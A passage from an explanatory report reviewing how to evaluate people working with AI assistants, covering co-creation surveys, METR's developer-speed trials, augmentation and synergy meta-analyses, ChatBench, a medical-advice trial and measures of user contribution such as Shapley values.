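The other two items, on following instructions and on patience, could reward the wrong behaviour. A retailer's process may run more smoothly when customers follow instructions, but one of the shop owner's better decisions was to delete the assistant's promise to hire a mechanic. Rewarding patience can be even worse, because if she let an invented sales figure stand, she might score highly and take on a loan she cannot repay.

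Other items transfer easily but are weak measures of value. Five of the 29 are about being friendly, polite or otherwise civil. Others cover recommending the assistant and reporting its faults, which mainly benefit the developer. Merz and colleagues deliberately measure value to the company. Their own questionnaire, which they built over eight studies, estimates how valuable customers are to a brand based on their knowledge, skills, creativity and connections, and on their passion, trust and commitment. An evaluator who used it on an assistant would learn which users are most useful to the company.

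A scale's name can also be misleading about what it measures. Yi and Gong describe theirs as a measure of behaviour, but Lorenzo-Romero and colleagues call the same items a "co-creation value scale", although none of the items is about whether the customer ended up better off. A total score would hide differences between the eight kinds of behaviour, which aren't always strongly correlated. In the Spanish survey, the scores for responsible behaviour and for helping other customers shared 72% of their variance, whereas feedback shared at most 21% with any other kind.

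Researchers who adapt these items to AI may measure activity around a product rather than work done with it. *From “Human-to-Human” to “Human-to-Non-human”* (2022) includes one item about getting information on AI products through a community and another about publishing reviews of them. A shop owner could agree with both without ever having finished anything with an assistant.

*Measuring customer value co-creation behavior* (Tommasetti, Troisi and Vesci, 2017) proposes a framework that looks more promising, because its eight activities include learning together and changing one's habits. Both matter to someone who will need a second loan application. But the framework covers only the first stage of building a scale, deciding what to include. *Construction and validation of customer value co-creation attitude scale* (Shamim, Ghazali and Albinsson, 2017) measures attitudes to co-creation,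 which are further from its results than behavior is.

### A survey about ChatGPT and travel

In *Exploring value co-creation and co-destruction between consumers & generative artificial intelligence (GAI)*, Bui, Filimonau and Sezerel (2025) applied the theory to people planning trips with ChatGPT. They first interviewed 18 experienced users in Britain and Turkey for about 40 minutes each. One had spent a week on the Greek island of Kefalonia following an itinerary from ChatGPT. Others talked about uses they had only imagined. One of them had navigated with Google Maps but thought ChatGPT could do it.

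Bui and colleagues based most of their 30-item survey on the interviews, but adapted the items on co-creation, co-destruction and future use from earlier scales. In May 2024 they collected 410 responses online and discarded 28 from people who failed attention checks. All the remaining 382 people had used ChatGPT, but only 144 had used it for travel.

They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates all the proposed links at once. A coefficient of 0.5 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the first group of items tend to score half a standard deviation higher on the second, with the other predictors held constant.

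| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Help with planning → co-creation | 0.567 |
| Saving time → co-creation | 0.416 |
| Help during the trip → co-creation | 0.054, not significant |
| Limited knowledge → co-destruction | 0.416 |
| Inaccuracy → co-destruction | 0.202 |
| Effort of asking well → co-destruction | 0.129, not significant |
| Restricted access → co-destruction | 0.064, not significant |
| Co-creation → intention to use and recommend | 0.801 |
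| Co-destruction → intention to use and recommend | −0.229 |

Some of these estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for help with planning runs from 0.13 to 1.18, and the one for limited knowledge from 0.02 to 0.88.

Bui and colleagues conclude that travellers see more benefits than shortcomings, apparently because 0.801 is larger than 0.229. But the coefficients only measure how closely two sets of answers track an intention to use ChatGPT, so they can't support that conclusion. A rare but serious harm could have a small coefficient.

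The larger problem is that the survey measured "co-creation" by whether respondents were excited to plan a trip jointly with ChatGPT, were willing to spend time and effort on it, and believed it would make their journey better organised. Only the last of these is about a benefit, and most respondents had to guess because they had never used ChatGPT for travel. All three items on co-destruction are about what "might" go wrong. The answers are largely predictions, or foresight value in Liang and colleagues' term.

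The usual statistical checks don't catch this. The three co-creation items have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.914, well above the customary minimum of 0.7. Alpha measures how closely a set of items agree with one another. For k items, on a common scale, whose average correlation is r, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

so three items reach 0.914 when r is about 0.78. Three items about enthusiasm for ChatGPT could agree just as closely.

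A second check is whether each group of items is distinct from the others. Co-creation and intention passed narrowly, with a correlation of 0.829 against a limit of 0.86 set by the intention items. The two groups therefore share about 69% of their variance. Someone who says she is willing to spend time planning trips with ChatGPT will probably also say that she intends to use it for future travel. The coefficient of 0.801 may reflect little more than this overlap.

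### Satisfaction, and answers given all at once

An evaluator can test an item by asking whether someone who lost out would answer it differently from someone who gained. Excitement about planning fails this test, because a traveller can be excited about an itinerary full of closed restaurants. Satisfaction can fail it too if the researcher asks too early, as happened with the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment. Lorenzo-Romero and colleagues at least measure satisfaction separately, with items on whether the customer was satisfied with the activity and thought it had been the right decision.

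Timing also limits what a survey can show about causes. Bui and colleagues found that frequent users of ChatGPT scored higher on co-creation, and suggest that tour operators promote such tools. Frequent use might make people keener, but keen people probably also use ChatGPT more, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

*The psychological mechanism of value co-creation with human-centred generative AI robot assistants* (Li, Yuen and Teo, 2025), a survey of 607 people in Singapore, has the same difficulty. It reports that features such as autonomy, personalisation and a humanlike manner promote co-creation because they satisfy psychological needs, including the needs to feel competent and connected to others. That explanation is a chain of causes, but the evidence for it is correlations between survey answers. Respondents who simply like robots may rate the features, their own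 feelings and the co-creation more highly, which would produce the same correlations. Randomly assigning people a more or less personalised robot would be a better test.

Bui and colleagues tested for this kind of bias by checking whether a single factor could explain most of the variation in all the answers. The factor explained 30.3%, below the customary limit of 50%. This rules out a bias strong enough to dominate the whole survey, but a milder one could still inflate the coefficients.

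### Failures that customers notice

Users can explain in interviews why an encounter went wrong, which a coefficient can't show. For *The Dark Side of AI-powered Service Interactions* (2019), Castillo, Canhoto and Said interviewed 27 people in Malta who had used customer-service chatbots, most often those of financial technology companies. They treated co-destruction as a loss of resources such as time or goodwill, and found five causes of it.

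| Cause | What happened | What the customer mainly lost |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The customer couldn't tell whether she was talking to a person | A clear idea of how to behave |
| Cognition | The chatbot misunderstood, or kept giving the same answer | Composure |
| Affect | The chatbot showed no empathy in an urgent situation | Closeness to the company |
| Functionality | The request was too complex for the chatbot | Time |
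| Integration | The chatbot did not pass the customer on to a person | Information |

Customers mostly blamed the company, but accepted part of the responsibility for every cause except functionality. One man kept retyping his problem and getting the same question back, until he changed his wording and the chatbot pointed him to the right answer. He concluded that his first wording might have been at fault. His rewording was a form of co-production, but one that most companies would prefer customers didn't have to do.

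The chatbots of 2019 were far less capable than today's assistants, so the study is weak evidence of how often these failures happen now. Assistants probably misunderstand wording less often. Poor handovers to human staff depend more on how a company organises its service, so a better language model won't necessarily fix them.

Castillo and colleagues also started from the customer's point of view, so they could collect only failures that customers had noticed. A plausible but false figure in a cash-flow forecast is harder to notice than a chatbot repeating itself. The shop owner who let such a figure stand would have described a pleasant and productive evening if interviewed the next day.

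### Can users tell whether they benefited?

Besides misjudging fluent text, people can be wrong about something as simple as how long their work takes. In July 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

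Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 39%.

These developers knew their work and had done tasks with and without AI, yet they still got the direction of the effect wrong. Their error is a serious problem for items such as "ChatGPT can make my travel planning quicker", which Bui and colleagues used to measure time saved. It matters less for items about other parts of value. A developer who found the work less tiring with AI may have been right about that even if it took longer. Questionnaires are better suited to what only the user can know, such as how frustrated she felt or what she was trying to achieve, than to time or money, which can be measured directly.

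The developers in METR's first trial used AI tools from early 2025, and a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026 got different results. Among developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thought both estimates probably understated the benefit, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do part of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

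The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools. The follow-up gives no reason to discard the separate finding that developers misjudged their own speed, but that finding doesn't show that people always overestimate the help they get. Developers who refuse to work without AI may be right about how much time it saves them, but their refusal makes it harder to check whether they are.

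## Do a person and an assistant achieve more together than either would alone?

Because users can misjudge how much an assistant helps them, researchers often compare how well people do with it and without it. Suppose a lending expert marks loan applications out of 100 without knowing who wrote them. The shop owner scores 50 alone (H), the assistant scores 70 alone (A), and they score 85 together (T). Then:

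human augmentation = T − H = 85 − 50 = 35

synergy = T − max(H, A) = 85 − 70 = 15

Human augmentation is how much better a person does with the assistant than without it. Synergy is how much better the person and the assistant do together than the better of the two does alone.

Suppose a stronger assistant scores 90 alone, and the two of them score 88 together. Augmentation rises to 38, but synergy falls to −2. Her application is 3 points better than before, but it would have been better if she had sent the assistant's version unchanged. Perhaps she overruled the assistant where it was right.

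Augmentation and synergy can move in opposite directions because, whenever the assistant is better than the user, augmentation equals synergy plus the assistant's lead. That is 15 + 20 = 35 with the weaker assistant and −2 + 40 = 38 with the stronger one. A developer can therefore raise augmentation just by improving the assistant, even if the user adds nothing. A developer could also raise synergy by making the assistant worse on its own. Going back to the weaker assistant would add 17 points of synergy but lower the shop owner's score with the assistant by 3 points. An evaluator should publish all three scores so that readers can see which changed.

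### The three-arm experiment

Measuring both augmentation and synergy takes an experiment with three arms. Some people do a set of tasks alone, others do them with the assistant, and the assistant also does them by itself. The researcher assigns people at random and marks all the results the same way. Many researchers leave out the assistant-alone arm, so they can measure augmentation but not synergy.

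Running the assistant by itself is easy, but the researcher has to decide what to tell it. If it gets only a one-line request, it would spread the shop owner's sales evenly over the year. If it also gets her monthly accounts and a note that she doesn't plan to hire anyone, it might score 80 instead of 70, and synergy would fall from 15 to 5. But somebody has to find the accounts and write the note, and that work is part of what she contributes when she and the assistant work together.

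### What the meta-analyses found

The best-known summary of such experiments is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had all three arms and were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

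Augmentation, the gain from working with AI over working alone, averaged 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. Synergy, which compares the person and AI together with whichever of the two does better alone, averaged −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

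The average combines a synergy of +0.46 where people were better than the AI with one of −0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this difference with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 | −4 |
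| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 | 9 |

A pair can beat both its members only if they make different mistakes and can tell who is right. If each is right on 70% of the pictures and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 91%. The pair would score 91% if they always knew whom to believe, and 70% if they chose at random. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know birds can also tell when to trust the AI on them, whereas people who are poor at spotting fake reviews are also poor at judging the AI's advice about those. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the shop owner, who saw that the even forecast was wrong because she knew what her winters were like.

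Most of these experiments are also very different from writing a loan application. About 85% of the results came from choosing between fixed options, and in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Synergy was higher when people created something (+0.19), but there were only 34 such results, and the confidence interval included zero. Most of the AI systems were also older ones that could classify a picture but not discuss it.

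In October 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, restricted to generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and will repeat this as new papers appear. The agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation was 0.53, slightly lower than before, and synergy was −0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18. People and AI did better on both measures when they handled different parts of a task.

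Replacing classifiers with chatbots doesn't seem to have made synergy the norm. But only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the assistant alone, and the 54 experiments they came from may be unusual. Smaller experiments also reported larger augmentation, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, though a second AI agent rechecked the numbers in another 30 and found no errors.

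Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 results, found that most gave participants little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. There was tentative evidence that synergy was higher in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when participants got this feedback and negative synergy when they didn't. These comparisons are between studies, so other differences among the studies could explain the results. Still, a shop owner who uses the same assistant for a year gets feedback that a half-hour experiment doesn't provide.

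### Exam questions turned into conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) studied how people work with a chatbot on questions that developers normally put to the model directly. They took 396 questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam long used to compare language models. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Half the participants had to try each question themselves before opening the chat. Everyone earned ten cents for each correct answer.

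When the models answered in their own words, GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 percentage points. When people used the models, that lead shrank to 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who first answered the question themselves. In maths, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, so augmentation was positive but synergy was negative.

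The models' own scores also poorly predicted which questions users would get right. The correlation was about 0.45, whereas Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if users had simply received the model's usual answers.

The transcripts help explain why. Users typed in the question almost word for word, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. A user asked which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 would not round to 500 might leave out the numbers, get only a general rule and have to apply it without help. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which users gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. The user had received the right answer from GPT-4o in only 36% of them. In the rest, GPT-4o often failed because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out something important.

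Conversation also helped correct mistakes. Some users correctly answered questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of those conversations, the model gave the correct answer, apparently because of how the user had asked. In the rest, users chose correctly without its help, though some must have guessed luckily, since there were only four options. When people answered before consulting the chatbot, it led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

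### Medical advice for the public

Patients have to work out what to mention, whereas a benchmark question contains everything needed to answer it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants imagined themselves in medical scenarios. They named the conditions they had in mind and chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. For each of the ten scenarios, three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

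Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use any source they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
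| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group. Giving people a chatbot in place of their usual sources therefore did them no good. This is not quite negative augmentation, because the control group had help from those sources.

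Information got lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 began with a message that left out necessary details, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

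More information was lost when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The contrast between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours whoever names more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. Choosing a course of action is a fairer test because everyone gave a single answer. On that test, GPT-4o alone was right 64.7% of the time, still at least 20 points ahead of its users. Bean and colleagues ran the trial in late 2024, and today's models would surely do better alone. They doubt that this would automatically help users, because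 a more knowledgeable model still depends on users to describe their symptoms. Newer assistants might help users more if they are better at asking about symptoms.

### Skill at working with an assistant

If so much depends on the conversation, some people should be better at it than others. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the ChatBench data, with 11,008 answers from 667 people, to estimate this skill separately from how well each person does alone. They used item response theory, as Balepur and colleagues did for Planorama, but gave each person two abilities:

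alone: P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

with the assistant: P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(κ − β − γ))

Here θ is a person's ability alone, κ is their ability with the assistant, β is the question's difficulty for people working alone, and γ is the change in difficulty when they have the assistant. On a math question with β = 1 and γ = −0.8, Anna, with θ = 0 and κ = 1.2, has a 27% chance of answering correctly alone and a 73% chance with the assistant. Ben, with θ = 1 and κ = 0.7, is better at math alone, but the assistant raises his chance by only 12 percentage points, from 50% to 62%, compared with 46 points for Anna.

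A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted their answers better than a model with a single ability. Riedl and Weidmann estimate the correlation between the two abilities at 0.34, so people's skill at working alone would explain only about 12% of the differences in their skill with AI. That estimate rests mostly on people who answered just three questions alone. Among those who answered six alone, the correlation was 0.64, so solo skill would explain about 41%. The two skills seem to be distinct, but perhaps less so than the 0.34 estimate suggests.

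People who did worse on their own gained more from the assistant, and the variance in ability shrank by nearly 60%. This is partly a ceiling effect, because someone who already gets most questions right can't improve much.

Riedl and Weidmann also looked for what makes someone good at working with AI. They had language models rate users' messages for signs of perspective-taking, such as considering what the chatbot did and didn't know. People who showed more of it did better with the chatbot, and when the same person showed more of it than usual, the chatbot's responses tended to be better. Perspective-taking had no clear link with how well people did alone. It could plausibly help people work with an assistant, since a shop owner who realises that the assistant can't know about January will tell it. But perspective-taking is hard to see in a short message, and individual human raters barely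 agreed about it. A clear message might also get a better response whatever its writer was thinking. An experiment that taught some users to think about what the assistant knows would be better evidence.

Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 points and Llama raised them by 16. They call these gains synergy, but this report calls them augmentation because the comparison is with the person alone. Their results on synergy, as this report defines it, seem to conflict with those of Chang and colleagues. Riedl and Weidmann find that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, whereas Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better alone in maths.

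The likely reason is the assistant-alone score. Riedl and Weidmann put GPT-4o 32 points ahead of Llama, not 25, so they evidently used different scores for the models. Chang and colleagues had also tested the models by making them reply with a single letter, which often gave quite different results from letting them answer freely. The same conversations can therefore show positive or negative synergy, depending on how the researcher questions the assistant when testing it alone. The sensible comparison lets the assistant answer freely, as it would if a person handed it the whole question.

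Riedl and Weidmann found somewhat better evidence of synergy on questions that both the person and the model would probably get wrong alone. On these questions, pairs beat the more accurate partner by 4.6 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 8.1. The researchers also analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and reasons but couldn't reply. Whenever that AI was wrong, people did worse with it than without it. Being able to question an assistant may protect users from its mistakes, but the tasks and the AI also differed between the two experiments.

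### Making the pair the thing that is tested

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, want developers to routinely test people and assistants together. They call such tests centaur evaluations, after the half-human, half-horse creature. They argue that benchmarks direct research, so developers who test models only against humans will build models that replace people.

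A centaur evaluation specifies who takes part, what they and the assistant can see and do, and how to score the result. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, expresses the result as a production function, Y = f(K, L), where Y is the pair's performance, K is the amount of computing the assistant may use, and L is the minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the person's performance alone, f(0, L), and setting L to zero gives the assistant's, f(K, 0).

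This lets evaluators ask how much another minute of the user's time adds. Suppose the shop owner spent an hour raising the weaker assistant's score from 70 to 85, an average of a quarter of a point per minute. If the score had reached 84 after ten minutes, once she had typed in the winter figures, the other fifty minutes added only one point. An evaluator could discover this by varying the time limit, but not from the final score alone. The project has yet to publish evaluations of its own.

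Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar case and propose thirteen metrics in three groups.

| Group | What it includes | What an evaluator could record for the loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Team task performance | Quality, efficiency, robustness, novelty | The expert's mark and the hours spent |
| Human-centric outcomes | Satisfaction, learning, mental effort, well-placed trust, sense of control | Whether she kept the correct figures and rejected the false ones |
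| Collaborative fluency | Effort spent communicating, shared understanding, adaptability, recovery from mistakes | How many messages it took to fix the even forecast |

They accept that no fixed weighting would suit every kind of work. When an assistant drafts a document for someone to edit, they would prioritize how much the document improves and how easy it is to revise. When an assistant advises and a person decides, they would look at whether the person overrules the assistant at the right times.

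The obvious objection to testing with real participants is cost. Kulveit and colleagues reply that developers could share testing platforms and hire participants through specialist firms, as drug companies do for clinical trials. Developers could also screen early versions with ordinary benchmarks and simulated users, and save real participants for assistants that are close to release. This seems workable, though Arena, one of the precedents they cite, is weak because its participants only vote.

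People also vary, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues suggest standard remedies, such as larger samples and having the same person work both with and without the assistant. They add that this variety can be part of the test, since a good assistant should adapt to different users. They consider participants' skill at working with AI an especially important source of noise and want researchers to measure it first. Riedl and Weidmann's method is a start, but it would need more than three questions per person to measure any individual's skill reliably.

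For a first trial, Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving real software problems to developers alone, to an AI alone, and to developers who either work alongside the AI or hand it jobs and return later. Finding developers willing to work without AI may be hard, as METR's follow-up trial showed.

Joint scores also might not give developers the incentives these researchers hope for. In the loan example, the joint score rose from 85 to 88 because the assistant became better at doing the job by itself. A developer competing on joint scores could keep improving the assistant's solo performance until users had nothing to do.

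### When the assistant can do the whole job

Assistants increasingly finish day-long tasks unaided, and this may make synergy impossible. On a scale that ends at 100, synergy can't exceed 100 − A, where A is the assistant's score alone. If the assistant scores 98 alone, the shop owner can add at most 2 points, but she can take away many more. The meta-analyses support this concern, since synergy in the 2024 results was clearly negative wherever the AI was the stronger partner. If this continues, testing people and assistants together might mostly measure how much people lower the assistants' scores.

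This is probably right for many tasks as a prediction about the quality of outputs. But the assistant in the third arm is never entirely alone, because somebody has chosen the task, described it and decided how to mark the result. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models reached 94.9% on scenarios that doctors had written and checked. In the loan example, the shop owner decided that she wanted a repair workshop and that it was worth €30,000 of debt, and no score for the application reflects whether that was a good idea.

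She also has to judge the result by her own standards, as she did when she deleted the promise to hire a mechanic. Then she has to act on it by building the workshop and making the repayments. A self-driving car is a clearer case. Kulveit and colleagues agree that developers must test how such cars drive by themselves, and a passenger adds nothing to the driving. But the passenger still has to say where she wants to go, because even a perfect drive is worthless to her if it ends in the wrong town.

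This reply is a weaker defense than it may seem. A capable assistant with access to her accounts could find the winter slump on its own, ask whether she means to hire, and warn her that the debt is too large. Her part might shrink to a few decisions that take ten minutes, and a good application may need nothing more from her. How much of the result she could then call her own is a separate question.

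Average scores can also hide a reason to keep a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields such as radiology, a rare mistake may do far more harm than an ordinary one. If the shop owner usually makes the text slightly worse but occasionally catches an invented sales figure, she could lower the average score and still be right to check. This holds only if she would catch the figure, which an evaluator can test by planting false ones.

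Delegation is better for the user when she can say fully what she wants, can easily check or undo the result, and doesn't need to understand how the assistant got there. For example, if the assistant converts a year of receipts into monthly totals more accurately than she does, helping would take her an evening without improving the result. Spotting fake reviews may be another such task, since people in that experiment spent time on it and lowered the AI's accuracy from 73% to 69%.

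The models did better alone at choosing a course of action in Bean and colleagues' scenarios, so that looks like a task to delegate too. But a patient can't delegate noticing her own symptoms, and she may not know which ones matter. She would probably gain most from an assistant that asks about them and then makes one clear recommendation. The loan application falls in between, since the shop owner could delegate the arithmetic and layout but keep the decisions about borrowing and hiring. She would still have to understand the forecast well enough to defend it when the loan officer calls.

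## How much of the result came from the user?

The joint score of 85 for the shop owner and her assistant doesn't measure how much of the application came from her. User contribution, the part of a joint result that comes from the user, can mean three different things, though evaluators often treat it as one quantity. They may count how much she did, estimate how much of the output carries information from her, or work out how much worse the result would have been without her. The same conversation can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

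### Counting what the user did

Messages, minutes and edits are easy to count, but one person's hour of work can matter far more than another's. Comparing people with machines is even harder. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were working six hours for every hour the company's employees worked. If hours measured contribution, the employees would have contributed a seventh of the output.

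The same research gives a reason to doubt that figure. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. An employee who spends ten minutes choosing which of six drafts to send may affect the result more than the agents did by writing the other five.

### Tracing information back to the user

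Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, ignore effort and estimate what share of the information in a text comes from the user's input. They use information theory, in which a text contains more information the less likely it was. If x is what the user typed and y is the output, then:

self-information of the output: I(y) = −log₂ p(y)

self-information given the input: I(y | x) = −log₂ p(y | x)

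human contribution: φ = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that a language model produces the output y without the user's input x, and p(y | x) is the probability with it. The difference in the numerator is the mutual information, or how much less surprising the output becomes given the input.

Suppose a model with no input would write "Sales fall sharply in January" once in 1,024 attempts, which gives the sentence 10 bits of information. After the shop owner describes her winters, the model writes it once in four attempts, which leaves 2 bits. Her contribution to the sentence is (10 − 2)/10, or 80%. If the model would have written the sentence once in eight attempts without her input, it would start with only 3 bits, and the same message from her would contribute (3 − 2)/3, or 33%.

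To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They had language models polish the full text or write a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject. For all four kinds of text, the measured human contribution fell as the models received less input. Telling the model to write news in a formal, informal or story-telling style made little difference.

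Three people also judged which example in each of 1,500 pairs had more human contribution, and their judgements matched the measure 95.93% of the time. But Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements came where the difference was below 0.2. The measure can therefore distinguish a person's draft that an assistant polished from a text the assistant wrote from a title, but this result is weaker evidence that it can rank two people who both worked closely with an assistant.

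Companies often keep their models' probabilities secret, so Xie and colleagues also tried using one model's probabilities to score another's text, and the ranking stayed the same. They used Llama-3 to score real ChatGPT conversations this way. A user who asked ChatGPT to edit a text scored 92.86%, and one who asked for help with creative writing scored 16.14%.

An evaluator who has only the finished text can't calculate φ, because she doesn't know what the user typed. For this case, Xie and colleagues estimate the least that a person must have supplied for a model to plausibly write the text. These estimates agreed with the human judges almost as often, on 92.87% of pairs. But they can miss some of what a user supplied, because a predictable sentence that the shop owner typed herself would look the same as one the assistant had guessed.

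Xie and colleagues caution that information is not the same as creativity, and that a person who edits or selects AI text may contribute in ways the measure doesn't capture. For example, the shop owner deleted the promise to hire a mechanic, and the final text contains no trace of that edit. The measure also doesn't account for whether information is true. If she mistyped her January takings as €31,000 when they were €3,100, the false figure could carry as much information from her as the right one.

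### What would be lost without her

An evaluator has to compare the result with what would have happened without the shop owner to learn how much her part matters. In the three-arm experiment, the shop owner scored 50 alone, the assistant scored 70 alone, and the two scored 85 together. The score would fall by 15 points without her and by 35 without the assistant. These losses add up to only 50 points, so they can't be treated as each one's share of the 85.

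The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total in 1953. Imagine that the two join the job one after the other. If she comes first, she adds 50 points and the assistant adds the other 35. If the assistant comes first, it adds 70 and she adds 15. The Shapley value is each one's average over the two orders:

shop owner: ½ × 50 + ½ × (85 − 70) = 32.5

assistant: ½ × 70 + ½ × (85 − 50) = 52.5

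The two values add up to 85 if we assume, reasonably, that an application nobody writes scores 0. By this measure, she contributed 38% of the result.

Of her 32.5 points, 25 come from what she could have done alone. Her Shapley value would still be 25 if she sent the assistant's draft unchanged and the pair scored 70. With the stronger assistant, which scored 90 alone and 88 with her, she would get 24 points even though she made the application slightly worse. An evaluator who wants to know what her involvement changed should therefore also report the pair's score minus the assistant's solo score, which is 15 points with the first assistant and −2 with the stronger one, and should probably report it first.

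The shop owner's winter figures show that a message can supply little of the information in a result and still have a large effect on its score. If the finished application has 2,000 bits of self-information and her message about January and February accounts for 40 of them, the message contributed 2% by φ. But it raised the score from 70 to 84, so without it the application would have lost a sixth of its marks. If she had typed nothing else, her Shapley value would be 32 out of 84, or 38%.

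Other users would show different patterns, as in these examples.

| What the user does | Messages | Information from her in the text | Effect of her involvement on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types in the winter figures | One | Little | Up from 70 to 84 |
| Asks ten times for a warmer tone | Ten | Little | Almost none |
| Pastes in her own application, has the spelling corrected and ends up with a score of 55 | One | Nearly all | Down from 70 to 55 |

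The information measure needs only a transcript and a language model, whereas measuring the effect on the score requires more experiments. The shop owner can't write her first application both with and without help, so an evaluator usually has to estimate her solo score from similar people. Shapley values calculated this way describe an average user rather than her. An evaluator could also calculate a value for each of her contributions, such as the winter figures and the choice of layout, but ten contributions would require running and marking 1,024 combinations.

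### AI text in a professional's report

In longer work, researchers can follow the assistant's text from the conversation into the finished product. For *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) hired 34 finance professionals to value a fictitious tyre manufacturer that was considering a merger. Participants had ten hours and access to GPT-4o. The researchers divided the job into 116 subtasks, and people with supervisory experience in finance graded the work on each one. The main analysis covers 1,178 observations, each of one participant on one subtask.

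Lepine and colleagues measured how much AI text participants used by matching sentences in the conversation to similar sentences in the final report, to catch paraphrases as well as copies. They also estimated two kinds of mental load from the transcripts. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the subtask. Extraneous load is avoidable effort, such as sorting through advice on choosing comparable companies after asking about future cash flows.

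| What the transcript shows | Coefficient for the quality of the work |
|---|---|
| More AI text in the report | 0.32 to 0.35 |
| Higher intrinsic load | About −0.15 |
| Higher extraneous load | −0.47 to −0.49 |

Participants did better on subtasks where they used more AI text, and worse where the conversation was harder to follow. The strongest predictor of lower quality was the assistant turning to subtasks the user hadn't raised. Muddled requests from users tended to get somewhat more muddled responses, but Lepine and colleagues found no reliable sign that muddled responses made users' next requests worse.

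Less experienced participants gained more from each unit of AI text and lost more when extraneous load was high. More experienced participants tended to take more AI text into their reports when load rose, and Lepine and colleagues suggest that their expertise helped them choose what to use. In an earlier analysis of the same participants, the benefit also varied widely between participants. For a typical participant, using one more unit of AI text was associated with 65% higher odds of a better grade. For someone whose benefit was one standard deviation below typical, it was associated with 18% lower odds, and for someone one standard deviation above, with more than triple the odds.

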